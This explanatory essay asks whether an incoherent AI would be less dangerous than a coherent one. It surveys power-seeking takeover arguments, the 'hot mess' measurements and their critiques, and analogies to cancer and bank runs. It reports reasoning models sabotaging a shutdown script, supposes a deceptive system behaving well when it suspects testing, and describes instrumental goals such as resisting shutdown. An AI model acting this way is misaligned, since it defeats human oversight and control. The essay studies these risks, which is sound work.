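# Destructive processes without a common goal, and what they show about incoherent AI

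## The claim that an incoherent AI would be less dangerous

In discussions of AI risk, an incoherent AI is one whose harmful actions do not consistently serve one goal across runs or situations. A coherent AI's choices all serve the same goal across times and circumstances. The best-known arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on the scale of a whole society or more, deal with coherent systems. Some researchers have concluded that incoherent ones would be less dangerous. But cancer cells and the depositors in a bank run do a great deal of damage without sharing a goal. Whether such processes are any guide to AI depends first on how the argument about coherent systems works, and on which part of it would fail for an incoherent system.

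### The argument from power-seeking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put forward two theses that still underlie the argument. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so that a brilliant machine might care about nothing except the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, survival and resources among them, and would therefore be likely to pursue those means. Add a forecast that developers will build machines more capable than people, and the argument runs like this:

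1. Developers build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, hacking, persuasion and military strategy.
2. At least one such system has a goal that its developers did not intend.
3. The system pursues this goal consistently, whatever the time or situation. (This is the assumption in dispute.)
4. Staying in operation, acquiring resources and gaining influence would all help with the goal, so the system tries to do these things.
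5. People try to stop the system, fail because it is more capable than they are, and lose control of their future for good.

The pi machine shows why instrumental convergence does not require a desire for power as an end in itself. The machine will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It will also calculate more if nobody changes its goal, and if it gets better algorithms and more computers. People could prevent any of this, and they also take up matter and energy that could go into computers. Bostrom thought that even a modest goal might not limit such a system. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recheck that it had made 32, as long as the checking did not interfere with that goal.

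In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, assigned a probability to each, and estimated about a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later, he raised the estimate to above 10 percent. His argument concerns planners, which are people, groups or systems that represent an outcome and choose actions to bring it about. Thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random are not planners.

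Much of the case for worrying less about incoherent AI is already in Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that do not seek power. Planners differ from other hazards because they can resist. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that does not seek power may also do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem in time.

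Critics of instrumental convergence raise objections that apply even to a coherent system. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. So it is not enough to show that AI systems would find power useful. One also has to show that they would care so little about everything else that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

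Thorstad also examines an attempt to prove the point mathematically, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem concerns a model world with a finite number of states, each with some reward. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour moves that keep more future options open as favour moves that close them off. A machine that is shut down stays in that state, which closes off every other option, so the shufflings that favour avoiding shutdown tend to outnumber those that favour it.

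Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is far short of disempowering humanity, and that the result is easy to get around. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the machine only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that the machine will tend to go in and stay. A more important limit here is that the theorem describes agents that always take the best action for one fixed reward function, so it assumes consistency. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes instead that an agent's desires are drawn at random. He finds that instrumental rationality would still bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards preserving its present desires. The second bias would not apply to a system with no settled desires, since it would have none to preserve.

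### The hot mess hypothesis

A system that does not stick to one goal hinders its own progress. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. They will not get as far in any direction as either would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives has the same trouble if it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. Seizing power from humanity would presumably take many steps over a long period, with the later ones building on the earlier. A system that kept changing its aims would abandon some of those steps and undo others. On this view, we should expect such a system to cause accidents but not to take over.

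The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein named this idea and gave it a first test in a 2023 essay. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the classic argument assumes a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any human or human institution. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this for three reasons. Humans are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves all the time. When language models misbehave, they are almost never following a clear alternative goal, and small changes in the wording of a request or in the random seed can change what they do. Serving a single goal also constrains behaviour very tightly, and that constraint ought to be harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which agents generally become less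 coherent as they become more intelligent.

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five subjects then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. The second group's instructions explained coherence in several ways, including how well one could account for the entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed set of preferences. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the subjects the hypothesis.

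Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the entities that one group judged more intelligent on average were the ones that the other group judged less coherent. The pattern was less consistent across categories. At the same estimated intelligence, the models were judged far less coherent than living creatures.

This is thin evidence about future AI, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment. Only eleven people did the ranking, and they had similar backgrounds. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have meant different things by it. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people might mistake intelligent behavior for incoherence. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand less of what they do.

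A related worry is that simple things look coherent because a short description is enough to predict them. An oak tree is very predictable, but it would not learn to pull a lever for water. The list of institutions may also be biased. Someone asked to name institutions will think of famous ones, and institutions that are neither clever nor well organised seldom become famous. If the list omits them, cleverness and coherence will seem to trade off against each other even if they are unrelated.

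Sohl-Dickstein concluded that misalignment was more likely to come from incoherence, and that its risks would then be more like those of industrial accidents or misinformation than of human extinction. Such misalignment would also be less surprising, because incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, have since measured how much of AI models' error comes from variation between repeated runs. They also expect industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

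### First replies

Sohl-Dickstein supplied one of the best replies to the essay. He argued that the capability an entity applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. To use invented numbers, a system with a capability of 10 that uses half of it coherently applies 5, while a system with a capability of 100 that uses only a fifth of it coherently applies 20. The larger system is less coherent but four times as effective. If capability grows faster than coherence falls, the survey's result could hold at every level of capability and the danger would still increase. Sohl-Dickstein thought that experiments could and should determine which changes faster.

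Developers also have reason to make AI systems more coherent, because they want systems that finish tasks, and a system that keeps undoing its own work finishes few of them. Grace's 2021 essay describes three ways systems could become more coherent: a system might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its makers might revise them, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans have not become consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

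Critics of the hot mess essay have also replied that the thing to measure is a system's influence over its surroundings, not its coherence, because a system with enough influence is dangerous however muddled its motives are. Humans are the obvious example. Carlsmith mentions Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as signs of how far people control their environment, and the people who built them were presumably as inconsistent as everybody else. Carlsmith's own version of the power-seeking argument does not need supercoherence either. A system need not plan in all circumstances or keep the same objectives across them, and human levels of consistency might be enough. This weakens the hot mess hypothesis as an answer to Carlsmith, but it does not settle the case of a system much less consistent than a person.

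Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, partly agrees with Sohl-Dickstein in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei says that one of the most important hidden assumptions in the pessimistic argument is that an AI will have a single, coherent, narrow goal, and that real models have not borne this out. But AI models develop many strange behaviours, and Amodei expects some of these to be coherent and persistent, and some to be destructive. A model might decide, for instance, that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Amodei also expects models to become coherent over longer periods, because longer tasks require it. If that is right, the average incoherence of AI systems is little reassurance, because a rare exception could do the harm.

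Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, offers a different kind of reassurance, which does not require an inconsistent system to be bad at its job. Grace starts with the utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores best on one fixed valuation of outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that affects the score. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could in principle agree on red cubes, but they are rivals if energy is scarce.

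Real systems do not maximise exactly, if only because doing so is computationally intractable. Grace calls a system that pushes towards a goal without maximising anything a pseudo-agent, and allows that weak pseudo-agents could be even less like maximisers than people are. A household robot, for example, could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if it is in the hallway, or raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands down. It could tidy a house reliably for years without looking for strange new ways to tidy or tending to become more consistent. An AI that worked to make Walmart profitable might forecast and plan much as a manager does, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

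Grace suggests that buyers might even prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace also compares them to corporations, which are powerful and loosely goal-directed, do not share humanity's goals, and cause problems that people have so far kept more or less under control. But humans are pseudo-agents too, and Grace finds them enough like maximisers to be alarming. Grace considers it an empirical question how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster, and ends the post by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

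### Destruction without a planner

The household robot is harmless because its reflexes suit the house and it works there alone. It is less clear what would happen if thousands of such systems copied themselves, competed or reacted to one another. In a related footnote, Carlsmith says that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they replicate themselves, although they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

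Five other kinds of process look like counterexamples to the reassuring claim. Cancer is a product of selection, the spread of heritable variants that leave more copies than others. Cells that divide when they should stop and survive when they should die outgrow their neighbours, and may eventually kill the body they live in. An invasive species can overrun a new habitat and drive native species to extinction, though each animal or plant only feeds and breeds. The market crashes of October 1987 and May 2010 involved positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Falling prices led trading programs to sell, and their selling pushed prices down further. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and together they can ruin a bank that would have survived if they had all waited. Crowds can turn violent without a leader because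 people have different thresholds, meaning the number or share of others who must act before they do. A few people who will act alone can set off a riot that most of those present would never have started.

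## Deciding what "incoherent" means and measuring it

People who call an AI system incoherent can mean at least four different things. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its website. The agent could be incoherent:

- between runs, if it repairs a fault the first time and deletes the customer database the second time, with the same instructions and the same starting point;
- within one run, if it spends the morning making backups and the afternoon deleting them;
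- between situations, if it guards customers' data during maintenance but sells the data when its task is to raise revenue;
- between copies, if the company runs a thousand copies at once and they work towards different ends.

A system can be incoherent in one of these ways and not in the others. An agent that picked a random goal at the start of each run and pursued it to the end would be incoherent between runs but coherent within each one. The argument that an incoherent system could not seize power, because it would abandon or undo its own steps, is about incoherence within a run. Most of the measurements are of incoherence between runs, which is much easier to study because researchers can give a model the same question many times and compare the answers.

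### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues did this with a standard tool from statistics. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

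The result is a number from 0 to 1. Here are four invented models answering a question whose right answer is 0:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3 at random | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 or 4 at random | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 at random | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first two models are equally wrong on average, but only one is wrong in the same way every time. Because error-incoherence describes the kind of error a model makes rather than the amount, the last model gets the highest possible score even though it is almost always nearly right.

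Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed. Its answers varied because language models choose words partly at random and, on the multiple-choice tests, because the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt. For a set of questions, they divided the total variance by the total error.

Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities across the options. Its main form uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and measured how far the results were from passing every test. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied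 in meaning.

They ran these experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks came from GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (real software bugs to fix) and a set of questions such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question because they found that the overall estimates stabilized at about that number.

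### What the experiments found

The clearest result is that, on every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty could explain some of this, because models think for longer about hard questions and make more slips on them. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. The same thing happened on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions. So difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, though long reasoning may be a symptom of a model going astray as well as a cause.

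In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time it answered a question about being disconnected. Making models reason for longer through the settings that developers provide slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Reasoning that ran long without a change in settings had a different effect.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard questions.

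Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of goal-seeking. They trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. They then ran each network from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

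Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. In a test with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging E of them divided the variance by E, as theory predicts. In the invented example, averaging nine answers from the model that says 3 or −3 would reduce the variance from 9 to 1, but it would not improve the model that always says 3. Averaging is of limited use to an agent acting in the world, because some actions, such as deleting a database during a repair, can't be undone by averaging them with other attempts.

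Hägele and colleagues did not test why variance grows with length, but they suggest that small deviations accumulate over a series of steps unless something corrects them. Their conclusions also depend on where bias comes from. Some comes from a model's failure to do what its training rewarded, and some comes from training that rewarded the wrong thing. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, but they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers do reward the wrong thing. Their findings therefore offer little reassurance about an AI system that has learned to do the wrong thing because its training rewarded it.

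### The dispute over what the measure shows

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the researchers of switching between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. The critic also imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. That model is very incoherent by the formula, and the critic asks why this should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests.

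Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but thinks the nearly unbiased model would put people in "a much better position". He argues that when it pursued a goal it was not trained for, that goal would vary between instances and over time. The experiments support the claim about variation between instances better than the claim about variation over time. They show that errors vary more across separate long attempts than across separate short ones, but not that a model changes its goal partway through an attempt.

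Variation between runs also does not imply the lack of a goal. A good poker player bluffs at random because opponents could exploit a predictable pattern. A record of the player's bets would have high variance, even though the player wants to win every hand.

The two sides also disagree about deception. The critic says the paper more or less assumes that AI systems don't hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a system that did so would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is right if the test brings out the behaviour. But if a system behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, it would make only ordinary mistakes in a benchmark, and those could be as random as the mistakes of a system with no hidden aims.

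The critic argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two settings are the small 2023 survey of people's impressions and the toy networks.

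The critic also gives the toy networks little weight, because a small network that misses the bottom of the bowl is incapable rather than misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein defends such evidence in general by saying that trends measured in small systems have often continued in large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent AI. This is a reasonable argument about how much error to expect, but it is less convincing on whether bias in a toy network and a wrong goal in a powerful agent are the same sort of thing.

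In the discussion below the critical post, a co-author of the paper agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but stood by the paper.

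Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to call the results "a piece of evidence" that AI failures may look like industrial accidents, where the original called them evidence. They kept the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They removed a warning that incoherent AI is not safe AI and that industrial accidents can do serious harm, and put a paragraph on the limits of the method in its place. That is a pity, because the warning was one of the more defensible parts of the post.

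### A problem with the ratio

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original paper's code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for error-incoherence, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times scored 0.125. A model that chose each option three times scored 0.940, so by this measure the nearly perfect model was more incoherent than the one that was guessing.

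The reason is that, for multiple-choice answers, the formula comes close to a simple fraction:

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ answers that are wrong

If the usual answer is right, every departure from it is an error, so the fraction is 1 however rare the departures are. If the usual answer is wrong, the fraction for the second model is one-ninth divided by eight-ninths, or 0.125. The simpler version of the measure, which uses squared distances, has the same problem. It gives about 0.89 for the model that is nearly always right, 0.11 for the one that is nearly always wrong, and 0.5 for the guesser.

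The same thing can happen over a whole test, for example when two models answer ten questions ten times each. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer on five questions and is right eight times out of ten on each of the others. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, so it scores 10/60, or 0.17. The stronger model always gives the same wrong answer on one question and is right nine times out of ten on each of the rest. It departs from its usual answer 9 times and is wrong 19 times, so it scores 9/19, or 0.47. The stronger model therefore looks nearly three times as incoherent, even though it departs from its usual answer slightly less often.

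Graham and colleagues therefore reanalysed the original data using four other measures of how much the answers varied, such as how often two answers to the same question disagreed. All four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, even on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are more incoherent in any everyday sense. A narrower claim still stands, that as models improve, occasional lapses may make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

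The quirk is less of a problem for the finding about length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, and lower accuracy tends to lower the ratio, so the quirk should, if anything, have made the effect harder to see. It also cannot easily explain the difference between long and short answers to the same question, since the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Measurements on newer models

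Graham and colleagues also point out that a perfectly coherent model may give different answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. In one experiment, reasoning models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Most of this resistance, which had looked like a drive for self-preservation, disappeared when other researchers made clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

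To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The score is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all the answers are compatible, 2 if the model is evenly split between two positions, and about 1.22 if one answer in twenty contradicts the rest.

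Sixteen chat models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 1.06. But they answered single questions without tools, and most of those that could reason at length had that feature turned off. The test also ignores minor inconsistencies by design. It shows that current models seldom flatly contradict themselves on clear questions, but not how they behave after hours of work.

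Models that researchers had deliberately corrupted were far less coherent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code took about 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Asked about unintended goals, it answered once that it wanted as much power as possible and another time that it was breaking rules to make the world better. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so these results could support the idea that misaligned AI is incoherent, but the narrow training may be the cause instead. When Graham and colleagues trained models on politically slanted answers about economics, the models became less coherent, and mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored their coherence. These trials were few, but they suggest that a model that acquired a bad goal during broad training might not become incoherent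 in the same way.

Tests of AI agents on longer tasks find more variation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. One of their measures scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency as well as how well agents cope with changes in the instructions and predict when they are likely to fail.

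*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeatedly attempted 50 tasks, the score changed between attempts on 18 percent of the tasks for an agent running GPT-Sol and on 46 percent for one running Claude Sonnet. On a set of 87 tasks, the Sonnet agent succeeded at least once in five attempts on 24 tasks, but all five times on only 12.

Together, these results fit the original finding that newer models are steady on short, clear questions and less steady on long tasks. They provide much less evidence about goals, because an agent that repairs a program on Monday and fails on Tuesday may have been trying to do the same thing on both days.

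### Incoherence that repeated runs do not reveal

A model can also give the same inconsistent answers every time. Suppose it gives a 50 percent chance of rain, a 40 percent chance that a train will be late if it rains, and a 10 percent chance that the train will be late if it stays dry. The overall probability of a late train must then be 25 percent. If the model gives 35 percent every time, its answers have no variance, but its beliefs still contradict one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a way to detect this in language models. The method elicits the same probabilities with three different wordings and separates mismatches that vary with the wording from those that persist across all three.

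A model's values can also be incoherent between situations. Graham and colleagues cite Filip Trhlik and colleagues, who found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its current task, and Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, who found that models' stated preferences do not predict how they behave on real tasks. In their own test, Graham and colleagues asked models 20 mostly factual questions in three ways, for example with the offer of a tip or with a threat. Each of the 16 chat models kept the same position on at least 17 of the questions. So models may be consistent about facts even though their apparent priorities change from task to task.

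There is less evidence about incoherence within a single run. The co-author who suggested the new name for the measure also said that whether errors within a transcript are related to one another is a separate subject, which the team had not studied. Studying this would bear more directly on whether an AI system could stick to a harmful project long enough to complete it.

The later comparisons are mainly about incoherence between copies. Cancer cells, invading animals, trading programs, depositors and rioters are all parts of a process that has no goal of its own, but each part may be consistent. A depositor who withdraws money to protect it, for example, is acting coherently. Variation between runs also matters, because it becomes variation between copies when a company starts a thousand agents at once. If the agents' mistakes are independent, their average may be close to the right answer,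 but each action still has its own effect. If one agent deletes a database, the database is gone even if the other 999 left it alone. If the agents share mistakes or react to one another, the mistakes will not cancel even in the average.

Cancer also bears on incoherence within a run, because selection can build up useful changes over many generations of cells without any lasting aim. If steps can add up in this way, a system may not need a stable goal to go far in a harmful direction. Invasive species and the trading programs are relevant to changes of situation, though in these cases the surroundings change while the behaviour stays much the same. A habit that did little harm in one place or on an ordinary day becomes destructive in a different place or on an unusual day. The closest comparison for incoherence between runs is a riot, since two almost identical crowds can end up behaving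 very differently.

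## What a comparison with another process has to show

A tumour and a group of AI agents may both consist of many parts with no common goal. Tumours kill people, but it does not follow that the agents will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as one that starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one (the source) also belongs to the other (the target).

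Arguments of this form can be very good or very bad. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and it did. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they too had inhabitants.

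### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, writing in the 1960s, sorted the features of the two things into likenesses, differences and unknowns. (Hesse's own terms are positive, negative and neutral analogy, and the first two go back to John Maynard Keynes.) Here is a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, next to a rough attempt to do the same for a bank run:

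| | Billiard balls and gas molecules | Bank depositors and AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | both have mass | both may act on what they expect others to do |
| Difference | balls have a colour, molecules do not | companies can copy agents, but nobody can copy depositors |
| Unknown | whether both present the same size of target in a collision | whether many agents would react to the same news in the same way |

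Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to judge a comparison. The number of properties depends on how finely one divides them, and the known ones are not a random sample, because people who propose a comparison look for likenesses and people who object to it look for differences. Both problems apply to John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agreed in nine out of ten known properties, there was a 0.9 probability that they would agree in any other.

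Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica then than it is now. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. In the same way, tumours and AI agents may both need resources that run short, which is a reason to expect less harm.

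Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted one. She also rejected comparisons in which the target lacks something essential. Heat, for example, flows from hot places to cold ones somewhat as a fluid does, so scientists inferred that the total amount of heat never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other. Heat is therefore not conserved, although conservation was central to the comparison.

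Paul Bartha, who has developed Hesse's approach further, objects that whether a difference is essential depends on what one is trying to infer. He starts with an explanation of how the shared features produce the outcome in the source, then checks whether the target lacks any feature that the explanation relies on.

One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. With a perimeter of 20, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, while a 9 by 1 rectangle has an area of only 9. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? Boxes differ from rectangles in plenty of ways, so a list of likenesses will not settle it. The square has the largest area because two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and the two sides of a rectangle are such numbers.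 The same is true of three numbers. If a box has sides a, b and c, the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner add up to half the surface area, and their product is the square of the volume:

ab × bc × ca = (abc)²

The volume is largest when the three faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube. The analogy works because the fact that explains the result for rectangles also holds for boxes.

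Comparisons with AI are less tidy, but the same method applies. A bank run can ruin a bank because the bank has lent out most of its deposits and pays depositors in the order they arrive. AI agents that copy one another's answers resemble depositors in some ways, but we have no reason to expect a run unless the agents draw on something that can run out.

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and concluded that they were mountain tops. He was right, because light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. The moon also has depressions that look like seas, but they hold no water. Norton points out that warnings against false analogies help little in advance, because we recognise a false analogy only when we know the facts independently.

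This is less discouraging for AI than it was for the moon, because researchers can put a few hundred agents together and watch what they do. Benjamin Franklin took the same approach to lightning. In 1749 he listed twelve ways it resembled laboratory electricity, noted that metal points attract electricity, and called for an experiment to find out whether they also attract lightning.

### Existence proofs and forecasts

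How much a comparison has to show depends on its purpose. If someone claims that great harm requires a planner, one clear case of great harm without a planner refutes the claim, even if the case has nothing to do with AI. Grüne-Yanoff's *Appraising Non-Representational Models* discusses an argument of this kind. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of tokens at random on a checkerboard. If more than half of a token's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved the token to an empty square where fewer than half were. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule was only meant to keep each token out of a minority.

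Many people had believed that residential segregation required racist preferences, and Schelling's model gave them a reason to doubt it. As Grüne-Yanoff notes, a policy maker who wanted less segregation might therefore choose different policies. But Schelling did not claim that the tokens in his model moved as real families do, so the model cannot show what caused segregation in any real city.

*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges even the inference that what happens in a believable toy model could really happen. Tumours and bank runs avoid this problem because they do happen. But they prove only that harm of their kind and size is possible. A bank run shows that people with no common plan can ruin a bank, not that they could ruin a civilisation. It also does not show that harm can occur without any planning, since each depositor in the queue has a plan.

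*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* makes a similar distinction. Cigarettes are a fair reply to someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. They show that such technologies exist, but not that AI is one of them.

A forecast has to show that the mechanism behind the harm is also present in AI and give some estimate of how often that mechanism leads to disaster. Bartha thinks an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate, and can justify giving it a non-negligible probability, but cannot confirm it. People usually already know the facts in the comparison, so recalling that bank runs happen provides no new evidence about AI. Hesse thought some analogies could confirm a hypothesis.

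Writers sometimes treat an example that shows something is possible as grounds for a prediction. A comment on *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, a post about Sohl-Dickstein's essay, makes the familiar reply that humans sabotage themselves and still control the earth. This shows that self-sabotage does not rule out great power. But the commenter then concludes that if advanced AI is incoherent, alignment will be harder and there is more reason to worry. The example does not support that prediction, because humans may control the earth in spite of their inconsistency, and might control it more completely without it.

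The main text of *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* has a different problem. It asks readers to imagine giving the US Congress, one of the least coherent organisations in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, the power to achieve almost anything it wants. The author expects Congress would still pursue instrumental goals effectively. Perhaps it would, but the thought experiment assumes Congress already has this power, and much of the dispute is about whether an incoherent system could acquire it.

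People who find incoherence reassuring can make the same mistake. Industrial accidents, the comparison that Hägele and colleagues favour, show that a complicated system can fail badly without anyone intending it. But the damage from a refinery fire is limited partly because the refinery stays in one place, and the comparison is reassuring about AI only if something similar would limit the damage from AI.

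### Five tests for a comparison

Five questions help to establish how much a particular case can prove:

1. Are the parts coherent, and is the whole? A bank run, in which only the parts are, is a better comparison for a crowd of consistent AI agents than for one agent that keeps changing its aims.
2. Does selection, positive feedback or a threshold produce the harm? Each of these can make small actions add up to something that nobody planned. Without any of them, the harm may be just the sum of many separate accidents.
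3. How large was the harm, and could people undo it? A bank's failure may be a disaster for its customers, but it is far from a catastrophe.
4. What stopped the process? It may have used up what it needed to continue, or people may have intervened. An AI system might not face the same limit.
5. Does the same mechanism act on AI systems? It is not enough that the two processes look alike from a distance.

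The answers to the first three questions determine what a case can show as an existence proof, and they appear in the sections on cancer, invasive species, market crashes, bank runs and riots. A forecast also depends on the answers to the last two questions, which appear in later sections that consider the cases together.

Developers already practise a kind of selection when they keep models that perform well and discard others. But Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that whether selection makes AI systems selfish or dangerous depends on the selection pressures. Farmers who breed from their calmest cattle, for example, get calmer cattle. Anyone who compares AI to a tumour therefore has to show both that AI systems undergo selection and that they face pressures like those on the tumour's cells.

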